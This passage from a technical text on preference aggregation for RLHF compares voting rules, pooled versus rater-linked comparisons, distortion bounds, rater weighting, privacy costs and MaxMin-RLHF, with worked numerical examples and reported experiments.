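At $\beta = 0$ this is the original rule, and as $\beta$ grows the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest bound. The paper tested the trade-off on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. At $\beta = 0$, users would prefer the policy's choice to a random film 59.9% of the time (its win rate), and every film received at least 49% of its proportional share. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, but both gave some users' favourite films no probability.

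The paper also reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compares the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, followed by the smallest fraction of a proportional share.

| Task | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours, 1,000 simulated raters | 61.6%, 0.09 | 84.3%, 0.0003 | 85.7%, 0.00 |
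| Level of expertise | 76.1%, 0.14 | 76.4%, 0.13 | 77.0%, 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0%, 0.50 | 85.3%, 0.36 | 84.8%, 0.38 |

The differences are clear for colours but small for expertise. In the last two tasks, GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which adds noise, according to the paper. Even on the colour task, one group's favourite got only 9% of its proportional share at $\beta = 0$. None of the experiments measured how often a policy gave an answer that all raters considered worse than another.

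Proportional probabilities make sense for a question about favourite colours. But if 5% of raters liked a dangerous answer best, the model would give that answer at least some of the time, whereas RLHF would probably avoid it.

### When each comparison has one label

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF may need less repair than these proposals suggest. They observe that at most one person usually labels each comparison, so each recorded win rate is 0 or 1. If each pair has one label and scores are unconstrained, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their number of wins, which is Copeland's rule. It therefore follows the majority order when there is one, and ranks an answer first if it beats every rival.

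But the majority in this result is a majority of the people who labelled the pair, and here only one person did. If rater 4 compares the sharp joke with the mild one, the label favors the mild joke, although three of the five raters disagree. The theorem covers only agreement with the collected labels, which can differ from what most raters prefer.

The argument does not extend to Pareto efficiency. Xiao and colleagues call a ranking Pareto optimal if it matches the labels on every pair where all existing comparisons agree. When each pair has only one label, this includes every pair. If the labels form a cycle, which their assumption allows, no ranking can match them all.

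It also doesn't protect preferences that all the raters really share. Add a second sharp joke, a′, so that raters 1 to 3 rank a, a′, b, c and raters 4 and 5 rank b, c, a, a′. Everyone prefers the mild joke b to the refusal c. Suppose rater 1 compares both sharp jokes with the mild joke, and rater 4 compares both with the refusal. The mild joke beats only the refusal, but the refusal beats both sharp jokes. The fitted model gives the refusal a 75% chance of beating the mild joke. If the developer assigns a random rater to each pair, the refusal has more wins than the mild joke about 6% of the time and the same number about 25% of the time.

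For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with a single majority vote before fitting. When scores are unconstrained and every rater judges every pair, this produces Copeland's ranking and satisfies Pareto efficiency. The method cannot satisfy Pareto efficiency with linear rewards, because the fit uses only which option won each vote.

### The rules side by side

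Every rule in the table is anonymous if it breaks ties without regard to who the raters are. The second column assumes accurate data from every rater on each pair, except for random dictatorship, which needs only first choices.

| Rule | If every rater prefers x to y | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, free scores | x scores higher | equally many comparisons of every pair | no scores for new answers; can overrule majorities |
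| Bradley-Terry on majority votes, free scores | x scores higher | majority direction on every pair | no scores for new answers; ignores the size of majorities |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto | x ranks higher | majority directions and unanimous pairs | separability; raters must have linear rewards |
| Linear loss, evenly spread comparisons | x scores higher, even if unrated | equal coverage of all directions | can overrule majorities; data hard to obtain |
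| Linear reward with slack | x scores higher, but perhaps not in the linear part | majority directions and unanimous pairs | slack does not extend to new answers |
| Maximal lottery | y has probability zero | win rates for every pair | can ignore large minorities; more support can lower an answer's probability |
| Maximal lottery with a reference penalty | x gains on y relative to the reference model | win rates and a reference model | rejected answers remain possible |
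| Population-proportional | y has probability zero | win rates for every pair | the majority's choice is not certain to win |
| Random dictatorship | y has probability zero | each rater's first choice | ignores everything below first place |

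## What is lost when comparisons are pooled without rater identities?

Pooled comparisons do not show which judgements came from the same person. An anonymous rule may depend on the combination of judgements each person made, because anonymity requires only that the result stay the same when raters exchange complete ballots. A developer who replaces each rater's name with a random number can therefore still apply any anonymous rule, but one who also deletes the numbers can apply only rules that need only totals.

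### Anonymous rules and anonymised data

Write $c_i(x,y)$ for rater $i$'s judgement of a pair. Anonymity considers a single reshuffle $\tau$ of the raters, the same for every pair. A rule that works on pooled data must also give the same result when each pair has a reshuffle of its own:

$$\text{anonymity: } c_i(x,y) \to c_{\tau(i)}(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{pooling: } c_i(x,y) \to c_{\tau_{xy}(i)}(x,y)$$

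The Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries pass this stricter test because they can be computed from only the number of votes on each side of each pair. Random dictatorship fails it because win rates do not determine how many raters like an answer best. Averaging the raters' reward weights also fails because the developer first has to estimate each person's weights from that person's judgements.

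Suppose two raters score two answers from 1 to 5. Answer a receives a 5 and a 3, and answer b receives a 4 and a 2. Whether a Pareto-dominates b depends on which rater gave which score.

| Rater 1's scores for a and b | Rater 2's scores for a and b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 3 and 2 | both raters prefer a |
| 5 and 2 | 3 and 4 | the raters disagree |

Adding scores doesn't require the links between scores and raters, because the totals are 8 and 6 either way. A developer needs those links to check whether anybody objects to a, though unlinked scores are sometimes enough. If a's lowest score is above b's highest, both raters must prefer a. If a's scores were 5 and 1 instead, a would not dominate b under any matching of the scores. For the scores in the table, the unlinked lists show only that a is better in the anonymous sense of the Suppes-Sen principle.

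Pooling pairwise comparisons without rater identities removes only the information about which comparisons came from the same rater. Suppose the data contain two judgements for a over b and two for b over c. If raters 1 and 2 each made both judgements, then by transitivity both prefer a to c, although neither compared a with c directly. If four different raters made the four judgements, all four might prefer c to a.

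### Populations that produce the same pooled share

Suppose 40% of users choose answer x over answer y with probability 0.99, and the other 60% choose x with probability 0.10. The pooled share for x is

$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.456$$

so a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks y higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each user's utility difference between x and y is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x. The mean difference is therefore

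$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.4 \times 4.60 - 0.6 \times 2.20 \approx +0.52$$

which favours x. In a uniform population where everyone chooses x with probability 0.456, the pooled share would be the same but the mean difference would be −0.18. If each user gives one label, the two populations produce the same data, and collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 0.456 more precise.

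The sign changes because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If a user's utility difference more than doubles, from 2.2 to 4.6, their chance of choosing x rises only from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds nine percentage points to their expected vote.

Some people will disagree that choosing y is a mistake, since most users prefer it and majority rule would choose it too. The case for x assumes that total utility matters, and that consistent choices indicate strong preferences on a scale common to all users. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone can reliably pick the darker of two blues but hardly care which one they get. Estimating utilities this way requires a common unit, which was also a problem for Harsanyi's weights.

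Pooled shares don't reliably show which answer most users prefer. If 55% of users choose x with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.05, most users lean towards x, but its pooled share is only 32.5%. Pooling also hides unanimity, because users who all lean slightly towards x can produce the same share as users who are divided. With only two answers, this doesn't affect the ranking, since x ranks higher in both cases, but the developer cannot tell whether anyone prefers the other answer.

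### What pooled data cannot identify

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study how to train one policy for several types of user with different rewards. They aim to maximize the average reward across users. Their argument starts from the fact that adding a constant to all of one type's rewards never changes that type's choices but can change maximin's ranking. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) avoid this problem, and they weight users equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

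To show how pooling departs from this aim, they approximate the pooled share. With $\Delta_u$ for the reward difference of a type-$u$ user and $\bar\Delta$ for the average difference,

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\, \sigma''(\bar\Delta)\, \mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

Standard training leaves out the last term. When $\bar\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement lowers the share of the answer with the higher average reward. In the example with x and y, $\sigma(0.52)$ is about 0.63 and the variance term is about −0.33, so the approximation gives 0.30. The true share is 0.456, so the correction is in the right direction but overshoots, because the groups differ too much for a second-order formula to be accurate.

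Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from unlinked comparisons. One of their proofs starts with any population and dilutes it with indifferent users. If the original users make up one part in a thousand and all their rewards are a thousand times larger, the average reward is unchanged, but nearly every label is now a coin flip. With enough dilution, data from a population that favours x on average look the same as data from one that favours y. Another of their proofs uses two equally large groups that choose an answer with probabilities $\tfrac23 + t$ and $\tfrac23 - t$. The pooled share is always two thirds, but the average reward difference rises with $t$, from 0.69 when $t$ is near zero to 1.41 when $t = 0.3$. (The published formula omits a factor of one half and gives twice these values.)

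They also show that a broad class of estimators, which includes most practical learning methods, cannot recover even the variance term from unlinked data.

### What several judgements from one rater add

Two linked judgements are enough to detect disagreement. If a user judged x against y twice, with independent noise, the two answers would agree 88% of the time in the divided population and only 50% of the time in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate the variance. Let $J_1$ be the probability that the same user chooses x both times, and $J_2$ the probability that the user chooses x and then y. Then

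$$\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u) \approx \frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of the users' choice probabilities, and the denominator converts it into a variance of rewards. The developer trains a model on pairs of judgements that one person made about different questions, then uses it to predict the pair if both questions were the same. This means nobody has to answer the same question twice.

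For the divided population, $J_1$ is 0.398 and $J_2$ is 0.058. Fitting the corrected formula to the pooled share of 0.456 gives x a lead of about 1.3. The sign is correct, but the true lead is 0.52.

The correction can also get the sign wrong. Suppose half of the users choose x with probability 0.892 and the other half with probability 0.020. The pooled share and the probabilities for two answers are the same as before, so the correction again gives x a lead of 1.3. But the mean utility difference is now −0.89, which favours y. Two judgements per person therefore show how much people's choice probabilities vary, but not whether the strong preferences favour x or y. A third judgement would help distinguish the two populations, because users would choose x all three times in 38.9% of cases in the first and 35.5% in the second. If there are only two types of user, three independent judgements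 of the same pair determine the types' shares and probabilities exactly.

Shirali and colleagues also consider richer data, in which one user of every type labels every pair. Their method keeps only the pairs on which all types gave the same label. This works because the odds multiply:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{all choose } x]}{\Pr[\text{all choose } y]} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = \exp\Bigl(\sum_u \Delta_u\Bigr)$$

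Suppose two of the five types on a panel choose x with probability 0.99 and the other three with probability 0.10. When all five agree, they choose x about 93% of the time. The logarithm of those odds, divided by five, is 0.52, which is the correct mean of the types' log-odds. But the panel agrees only about once in 950 attempts, and the developer has to discard the rest. With more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the best one provably must discard every disagreement. The developer can avoid this restriction by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

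One experiment tested the unanimous-label method on Llama-3-8B, a language model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of a policy trained with DPO rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains don't account for the loss of data from discarded labels, because the experiment drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed.

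### How much welfare pooling can lose

In the proof that dilutes the population, a few users can have very large rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead limit every user's utilities to between 0 and 1 and ask how bad the result can be. They measure distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

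A user chooses x over y with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If each user provides one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.00 for $\beta = 10$, so the worst case deteriorates as choices become more reliable. When one answer has utility 1 and the other 0, users choose the better one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 5$. When choices are noisy, a user's chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to its lead in utility, so the pooled share of users who choose it tracks its average lead. When choices are nearly certain, a slight preference produces the same label as a strong one.

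The divided population fits this model with $\beta = 5$. The 40% might have utilities of 0.92 for x and 0 for y, while the 60% might have 0 for x and 0.44 for y. The averages are then 0.37 for x and 0.26 for y, so choosing y gives a ratio of about 1.4, well below the worst case of 2.53.

Nash learning reaches the lower bound, for reasons that Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) set out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Let $f(d) = 2\sigma(\beta d) - 1$ be the probability of winning minus the probability of losing for an answer with a utility lead of $d$. Between 0 and 1 this curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at zero, $\beta d/2$, and above the straight line $f(1)\,d$. For a user with utility $u$ for the policy's answer and $v$ for the best policy's answer, it follows that

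$$f(u - v) \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,u - f(1)\,v$$

In equilibrium no other policy beats the trained one on average, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. With $W$ for the trained policy's average utility and $W^*$ for the best possible, this gives

$$\frac{W^*}{W} \le \frac{\beta}{2 f(1)}$$

which equals the lower bound. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF does worse, and that DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model. The table gives their bounds for large $\beta$ and unlimited data.

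| Method | No limit on drift from the reference model | With such a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | at least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\beta/2$ | at least about $\beta/2$ |

When drift is limited and the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion is unbounded, even for a fixed $\beta$.

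Collecting more comparisons per user does not necessarily help, and keeping rater identifiers helps only if the aggregation method uses them. The same lower bound applies to any method that satisfies a relaxed version of the Condorcet loser criterion, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries. The criterion forbids choosing an answer that loses to every rival. In the divided population, x loses to its only rival, y, by 45.6% to 54.4%, so these methods choose y no matter how many labels each user supplies.

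Knowing which groups each user belongs to can help even with one comparison per user. Brodkey and colleagues train a policy that may answer differently depending on a user's groups, such as those based on account settings. Their method approaches the bound above for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but more are needed when the smallest group is small. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method doesn't solve the problem when everyone must receive the same answer, and it doesn't improve the worst case if group membership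 is unrelated to preferences.

### One participant's effect on the trained model

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures what each person's labels do to everyone else. It assumes linear rewards. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the features of the two possible answers to a question $z$. The impact of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\alpha_z\,(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \theta) - \tfrac12)\bigr]$$

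This adds up how far the model's choices depart from a coin flip, in the direction of each feature. A rater with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n^\top \psi$ compared with random answers. To find one participant's effect, the developer trains the model with and without that person's labels. If the impacts are $\psi$ and $\psi_{-n}$, participant $n$ changes participant $m$'s welfare by

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = \theta_m^\top(\psi - \psi_{-n})$$

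Calculating this requires knowing which labels to remove and what $m$ wants, so it requires identifiers.

Pooled training averages the raters' separate impacts under three conditions. The questions must have the same distribution in training as in use, each rater must supply the same fraction $\lambda_n$ of the labels on every question, and the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then

$$\psi(\text{pooled model}) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, \psi(\theta_n)$$

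The best fit matches the predicted choice frequencies to the observed ones, after weighting both by $\alpha_z$. The observed frequencies are averages over labels, so if some raters label certain questions more often than others, the frequencies for those questions depend on who labelled them, and no single set of rater weights describes the result.

Suppose Ann supplies 90 labels and Ben 10, all on one question where the answers differ by one unit of a single feature. Ann chooses x 80% of the time and Ben 20%. The pooled model then chooses x with probability

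$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

whereas equal numbers of labels would give 0.50. The impacts of models trained on Ann or Ben alone are 0.3 and −0.3, and the pooled impact is 0.24. Removing Ann's labels would change the impact by 0.54 and removing Ben's by 0.06, so Ann's effect is nine times as large.

The rule is still anonymous. If Ann and Ben exchange their complete records, the pool contains the same 100 labels, so the model is the same. The longer record gets more weight, whoever submitted it. But if they exchange only their opinions and keep their workloads, the probability of choosing x falls from 0.74 to 0.26. A developer who assigns workloads in advance can therefore give some people more influence, even though the rule is formally anonymous. With rater identities, the developer could give Ann and Ben equal influence by dividing the weight of each label by the number of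 labels its rater supplied, but this correction is impossible once the identifiers are removed.

Equal influence is not the same as maximising total welfare. In the divided population, with one unit of a single feature between x and y, the separate impacts are 0.49 and −0.40, and their weighted average is −0.044. The average utility difference is +0.52, so total welfare is highest when the model always chooses x, with an impact of 0.5. Each rater's impact cannot exceed 0.5 in size here, however strong the preference, while utilities have no such limit. (Because the impact still grows with the strength of the reported preference, raters may have a reason to exaggerate.)

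The paper also describes this difference in terms of small changes to the training mix. At the pooled solution, the welfare effects of giving slightly more weight to each source of labels average to zero, whereas at a mix that maximises welfare, each effect must be zero. In the example, giving more weight to labels from the 40% would raise total welfare, and giving more weight to labels from the 60% would lower it. These effects cancel on average, so the pooled loss does not show that a better mix exists.

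With rater identifiers, a developer could mix the raters' labels differently for each question to reproduce the average of the raters' weights. Labels from the 40% would have to make up about 59% of those on this question, which would give x a probability of 0.63. To choose x almost every time, the developer would then have to scale up the average weights.

### Datasets that keep rater identifiers

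Four datasets in *Algorithmic Impact* record which choices came from the same person. They cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The last, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 judgements from over 3,000 people in five countries, and 2,387 of those people gave at least 20 judgements each.

In the kidney data, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the same person had already answered, and people changed their choice in 6.9% of those repeats. Without rater identities, an analyst could not distinguish these reversals from disagreement between people. Records that identify the rater also show that participants disagreed mostly about the strength of their preferences on kidneys and food donations, whereas they disagreed mostly about the direction in the trolley problems and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, the estimates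 imply that pooled training leaves some people worse off than random answers would. Maximising total welfare does too, so keeping identifiers does not by itself protect minorities.

Rater identities are less useful when each rater makes few comparisons. In the paper, estimates of participants' effects on each other from two random halves of each person's choices had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, with about 480 comparisons per person, but only 0.46 in the food donation data, with 45 per person. Many large labelling projects may collect too few judgements from each rater to estimate individual effects reliably.

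Group labels are a cruder substitute for rater identities. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and others from a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda count ranked a middling answer first, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". But estimating one reward for all Republicans treats differences among them as noise, which repeats the pooling problem within each group.

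### The privacy cost

Judgements linked to the same rater form a profile of that person. One answer about a religious joke reveals little, but fifty answers about religion, politics and health may reveal beliefs that the rater never meant to disclose. Replacing names with random numbers offers limited protection. There are more than a million ways to answer twenty two-option questions, so one rater's answers may well be unique in a pool of a few thousand raters. Someone who knows how a colleague answered some of the questions could then find the colleague's record and read the rest. If raters see different questions, the list of questions alone may identify them.

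A developer can reduce this risk by keeping only the links that the method needs. The variance correction needs pairs of judgements by the same rater, so each pair can have a new random number instead of each rater having one number throughout the dataset. Correcting for unequal workloads needs only a weight for each label, which the developer can calculate before deleting the identifiers. Fitting a separate reward for each rater needs the full record, but the developer could do this internally and publish only the average. Outside researchers could not then check whose preferences the average had overridden.

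## When should a rater's weight depend on who the rater is?

A developer who keeps rater identifiers can use them to count some people's judgements more than others'. Four common reasons to do so are that some raters are more accurate, some people have more at stake, the raters may not resemble the users, and a minority may otherwise lose every time.

### Names and characteristics

Giving raters 4 and 5 double votes makes the mild joke win, but the mild joke loses if they exchange ballots with raters 1 and 2, so the rule violates anonymity. Suppose instead that the developer gives double votes to every member of the religion the joke is about, and that raters 4 and 5 are the only members among the raters. If they exchange both religions and ballots with raters 1 and 2, the double votes move with the ballots and the mild joke still wins.

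Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, define anonymity by this second kind of exchange. Let $U_i$ be person $i$'s utility function and $K_i$ any other information about the person that might matter, such as whether they work hard. The standard condition exchanges the utilities and leaves $K_i$ in place. Their condition exchanges both:

$$F(U_1, \dots, U_n;\, K_1, \dots, K_n) = F(U_{\tau(1)}, \dots, U_{\tau(n)};\, K_{\tau(1)}, \dots, K_{\tau(n)})$$

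A rule can satisfy this and still favour hardworking people. It cannot favour Ann merely because she is Ann.

But together with Pareto indifference, this mild condition can rule out favouring hard workers too. *Anonymous Single-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2004) shows this with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | utility 1, hardworking | utility 0, not hardworking |
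| y | utility 0, hardworking | utility 1, not hardworking |
| z | utility 0, not hardworking | utility 1, hardworking |

Outcomes x and z differ only in which person is in which position, so anonymity makes them equally good. Each person has the same utility in y as in z, so Pareto indifference makes those two equally good. By transitivity, x and y are equally good, although the hard worker is better off in x and the other person is better off in y.

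The argument depends on outcome z, in which the two people have swapped work habits. Comparisons between a model's answers rarely include such an outcome, because a rater's religion or medical training is the same whichever answer wins. When characteristics are fixed in this way, a developer can use the sum

$$W(x) = \sum_i w(K_i)\, u_i(x)$$

with positive weights that depend on characteristics. This satisfies strict Pareto, anonymity with characteristics, and a version of IIA that takes characteristics into account. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from giving doctors more weight on medical questions.

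But the condition is easy to satisfy in bad faith. A developer could give extra weight to anyone born in a certain town on a certain day, knowing that only one rater fits the description. The developer still has to explain why the characteristic is relevant.

### Competence

Accuracy is clearly relevant when a question has a right answer. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2006), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, study members who all want the correct decision but differ in how often they identify it. Let $\alpha_i$ be the probability that member $i$ says no when the right answer is yes, and $\beta_i$ the probability that the member says yes when it is no. If errors are independent, the best rule gives each member the weight

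$$w_i = \ln\left(\frac{1-\alpha_i}{\beta_i} \bigg/ \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\beta_i}\right)$$

and says yes if the weights of those voting yes reach a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely each answer was beforehand and how costly each mistake would be. For a member who is right with probability $p_i$ in both cases, the weight is twice the log-odds $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, and the factor of two makes no difference because it applies to everyone. Logarithms appear because each independent judgement multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

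Take three raters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with both answers equally likely and both mistakes equally costly. Their log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The second and third raters together have a weight of only 0.81, so the best rule always follows the first and is right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 79.2\%$$

of the time. It would take six raters with 60% accuracy, all agreeing with each other, to outweigh the first rater.

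Equal votes are safer when the developer's estimates of rater accuracy are poor. If all three raters are really right 60% of the time, so is the supposed expert, while a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. The developer is likely to mistake an ordinary rater for an expert if the test is short. A rater with 60% accuracy has about a 4.6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten test questions right, so a pool of 100 such raters would contain four or five apparent experts on average.

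Equal votes can also make good use of expertise. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, two members are each right two thirds of the time and a third, the expert, is always right. If all three vote for what they believe, the majority is right eight times out of nine. But if one of the weaker members always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel and the expert decides. This works only if the members know who the expert is, and raters working separately usually don't.

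### Weights from a rater's record

Developers often have no answer key for measuring raters' accuracy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates accuracy from the raters' agreement with each other. The method starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and estimates each rater's error rates against them. It then uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each label is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Bachmann and colleagues describe majority voting, sometimes with raters reweighted by estimated reliability, as a standard way to produce a single label.

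The resulting weights are unequal, but the rule is anonymous. Suppose Ann's record implies 90% accuracy, while Ben's and Cat's each imply 60%. On a new question, Ann answers yes and the other two answer no. The table compares weights that the developer calculates from the records against weights permanently attached to the names.

| What Ann and Ben exchange | Weights from records | Fixed weight for Ann |
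|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes |
| Complete records, including the new answer | yes | no |
| Only the new answer | no | no |

Anonymity requires the first two rows to match, because a rater's ballot here is the complete record. Weights from records pass this test and the fixed weight fails it. Neither method gives Ann and Ben equal influence over the new question, as the last row shows. (Unequal label counts give some raters more influence in the same way.)

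The method becomes unfair if a developer applies it to disagreements about values. Suppose the five raters compare jokes about twenty religions, and raters 4 and 5 oppose the other three every time. If the developer treats the majority's labels as correct, raters 4 and 5 are always wrong. An accuracy below one half has negative log-odds, so the method counts their votes in reverse. The developer could replace negative weights with zero, but raters 4 and 5 would then have no influence. Under equal voting, they would still lose these twenty comparisons, but they could decide the next one if raters 1 to 3 disagreed.

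### Stakes

Suppose ten people rate answers to a question about wheelchair-accessible routes. The two who use wheelchairs prefer a detailed answer, and the other eight prefer a short one. If all votes count equally, the short answer wins 8 to 2. But if the choice matters five times as much to each wheelchair user as to each of the others, weighting votes in proportion to stakes makes the detailed answer win 10 to 8.

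Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is a sensible requirement for AI systems, partly because people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration. They also note that a system can satisfy it by ignoring everyone, as the constant rule does. Unequal stakes are a good reason to consider unequal weights, but not necessarily to give up anonymity. A rule can weight raters by the stakes they report on their ballots and still satisfy ordinary anonymity, and giving extra weight to everyone who uses a wheelchair is compatible with the version that takes raters' characteristics into account.

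Stakes are harder to measure than to include in the weights. Raters 4 and 5 might say that mockery of their faith matters enormously to them, and raters 1 to 3 might say the same about free expression. No outside measure shows which group has more at stake, and a developer who accepts the raters' own reports gives the most influence to those who claim the highest stakes. Equal votes avoid that problem and don't require the developer to judge whose concerns are serious.

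A rater's stakes also vary with the question. Wheelchair users have more at stake in an answer about routes but not in one about tax, so a permanent extra weight would give them more influence over tax answers for no reason. Weighting raters by their stakes is therefore easiest to defend when the extra weight applies only to a narrow set of questions and the difference in stakes is obvious to everyone.

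### Representation

Unequal weights for raters can give users equal influence. Suppose that 80% of a developer's raters are under 35 but only half of its users are. If 65% of the younger raters and 25% of the older ones prefer answer x to answer y, x wins 57% of the raters' votes. The developer can weight each group $g$ by

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of users in } g}{\text{share of raters in } g}$$

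which is 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones. The share for x falls to 45%, so y wins. Each older rater counts four times as much as each younger one because each older rater stands for four times as many users.

These weights reduce the precision of an estimate from 1,000 raters to about that of one from 640 equally weighted raters. Reweighting also assumes that older people who take labelling work share the views of older users who don't. It can correct only for traits that the developer records, and dividing 1,000 raters by five traits with four categories each would produce 1,024 groups, most of them empty or nearly so.

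A developer can avoid much of this by recruiting a representative panel and counting everyone equally. *Whose?*, another chapter of the Stanford textbook, recommends stratified sampling, which sets a minimum number of raters from each group. Its example is an assistant that learns from academic peer reviews. A senior professor with time to spare writes 800 words, while an equally expert postdoc writes 400 at midnight. If the developer collects more data from professors because their reviews look more thorough, the assistant serves professors better. Postdocs then use it less, so the next round of data includes even fewer of their reviews. Stratified sampling may need more comparisons to reach the same overall accuracy, but it addresses the problem before anyone has to choose weights.

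### Protecting minorities with MaxMin-RLHF

A representative panel doesn't protect a minority that disagrees with everyone else. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, responded by training the model for whichever group was worst off. They divided raters into groups $u$ with separate rewards $r_u$ and looked for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r_u(y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

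where the last term penalises drift from the starting model.

The method finds the groups from the raters' choices. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's comparisons. It then refits each model to its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update trains the policy only on the reward of the group whose current reward is lowest.

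Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model must differ from a distinctive group's own reward, and that the difference grows as the group's share of the raters shrinks. They call their main theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward, but it compares the trained policy with the best policy for one group alone. When two groups want different policies, any shared policy, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, must fall short of that standard for at least one of them.

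The first experiment with MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when helping one group hurts the other.

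The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The single reward model's accuracy on one group's choices fell from 70.4% when the two groups were equal in size to 42% when the other group was 10 times larger. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original for each group, in three pairs of groups. Group B is the minority where the sizes differ.

| Method | Pair 1: A, B | Pair 2: A, B | Pair 3: A, B |
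|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, which appears to have learned its rewards from equally large groups. Its gains for group B over that row are 8.0, 2.0 and 3.0 points, compared with 10 to 15 percentage points over the last row. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 7 points for each figure. The gains are all positive, but the experiment provides little evidence about a group that is small in the training data.

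### MaxMin-RLHF and strict Pareto

Like maximin, the max-min objective violates strict Pareto, here at the level of groups. Suppose policy A gives two groups average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and policy B gives them 0.5 and 0.9. B is better for one group and worse for neither, but the minimum is 0.5 under both. If B is further from the starting model, A scores higher because of the penalty, however much the second group would gain from B. Leximin would rank B's rewards above A's, but a developer would also have to stop the penalty from deciding between policies with the same minimum reward.

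The objective satisfies weak Pareto for the rewards alone, but this guarantee applies to the rewards fitted to each group. If a group's reward model reverses a preference that all its members share, the policy can reverse it too.

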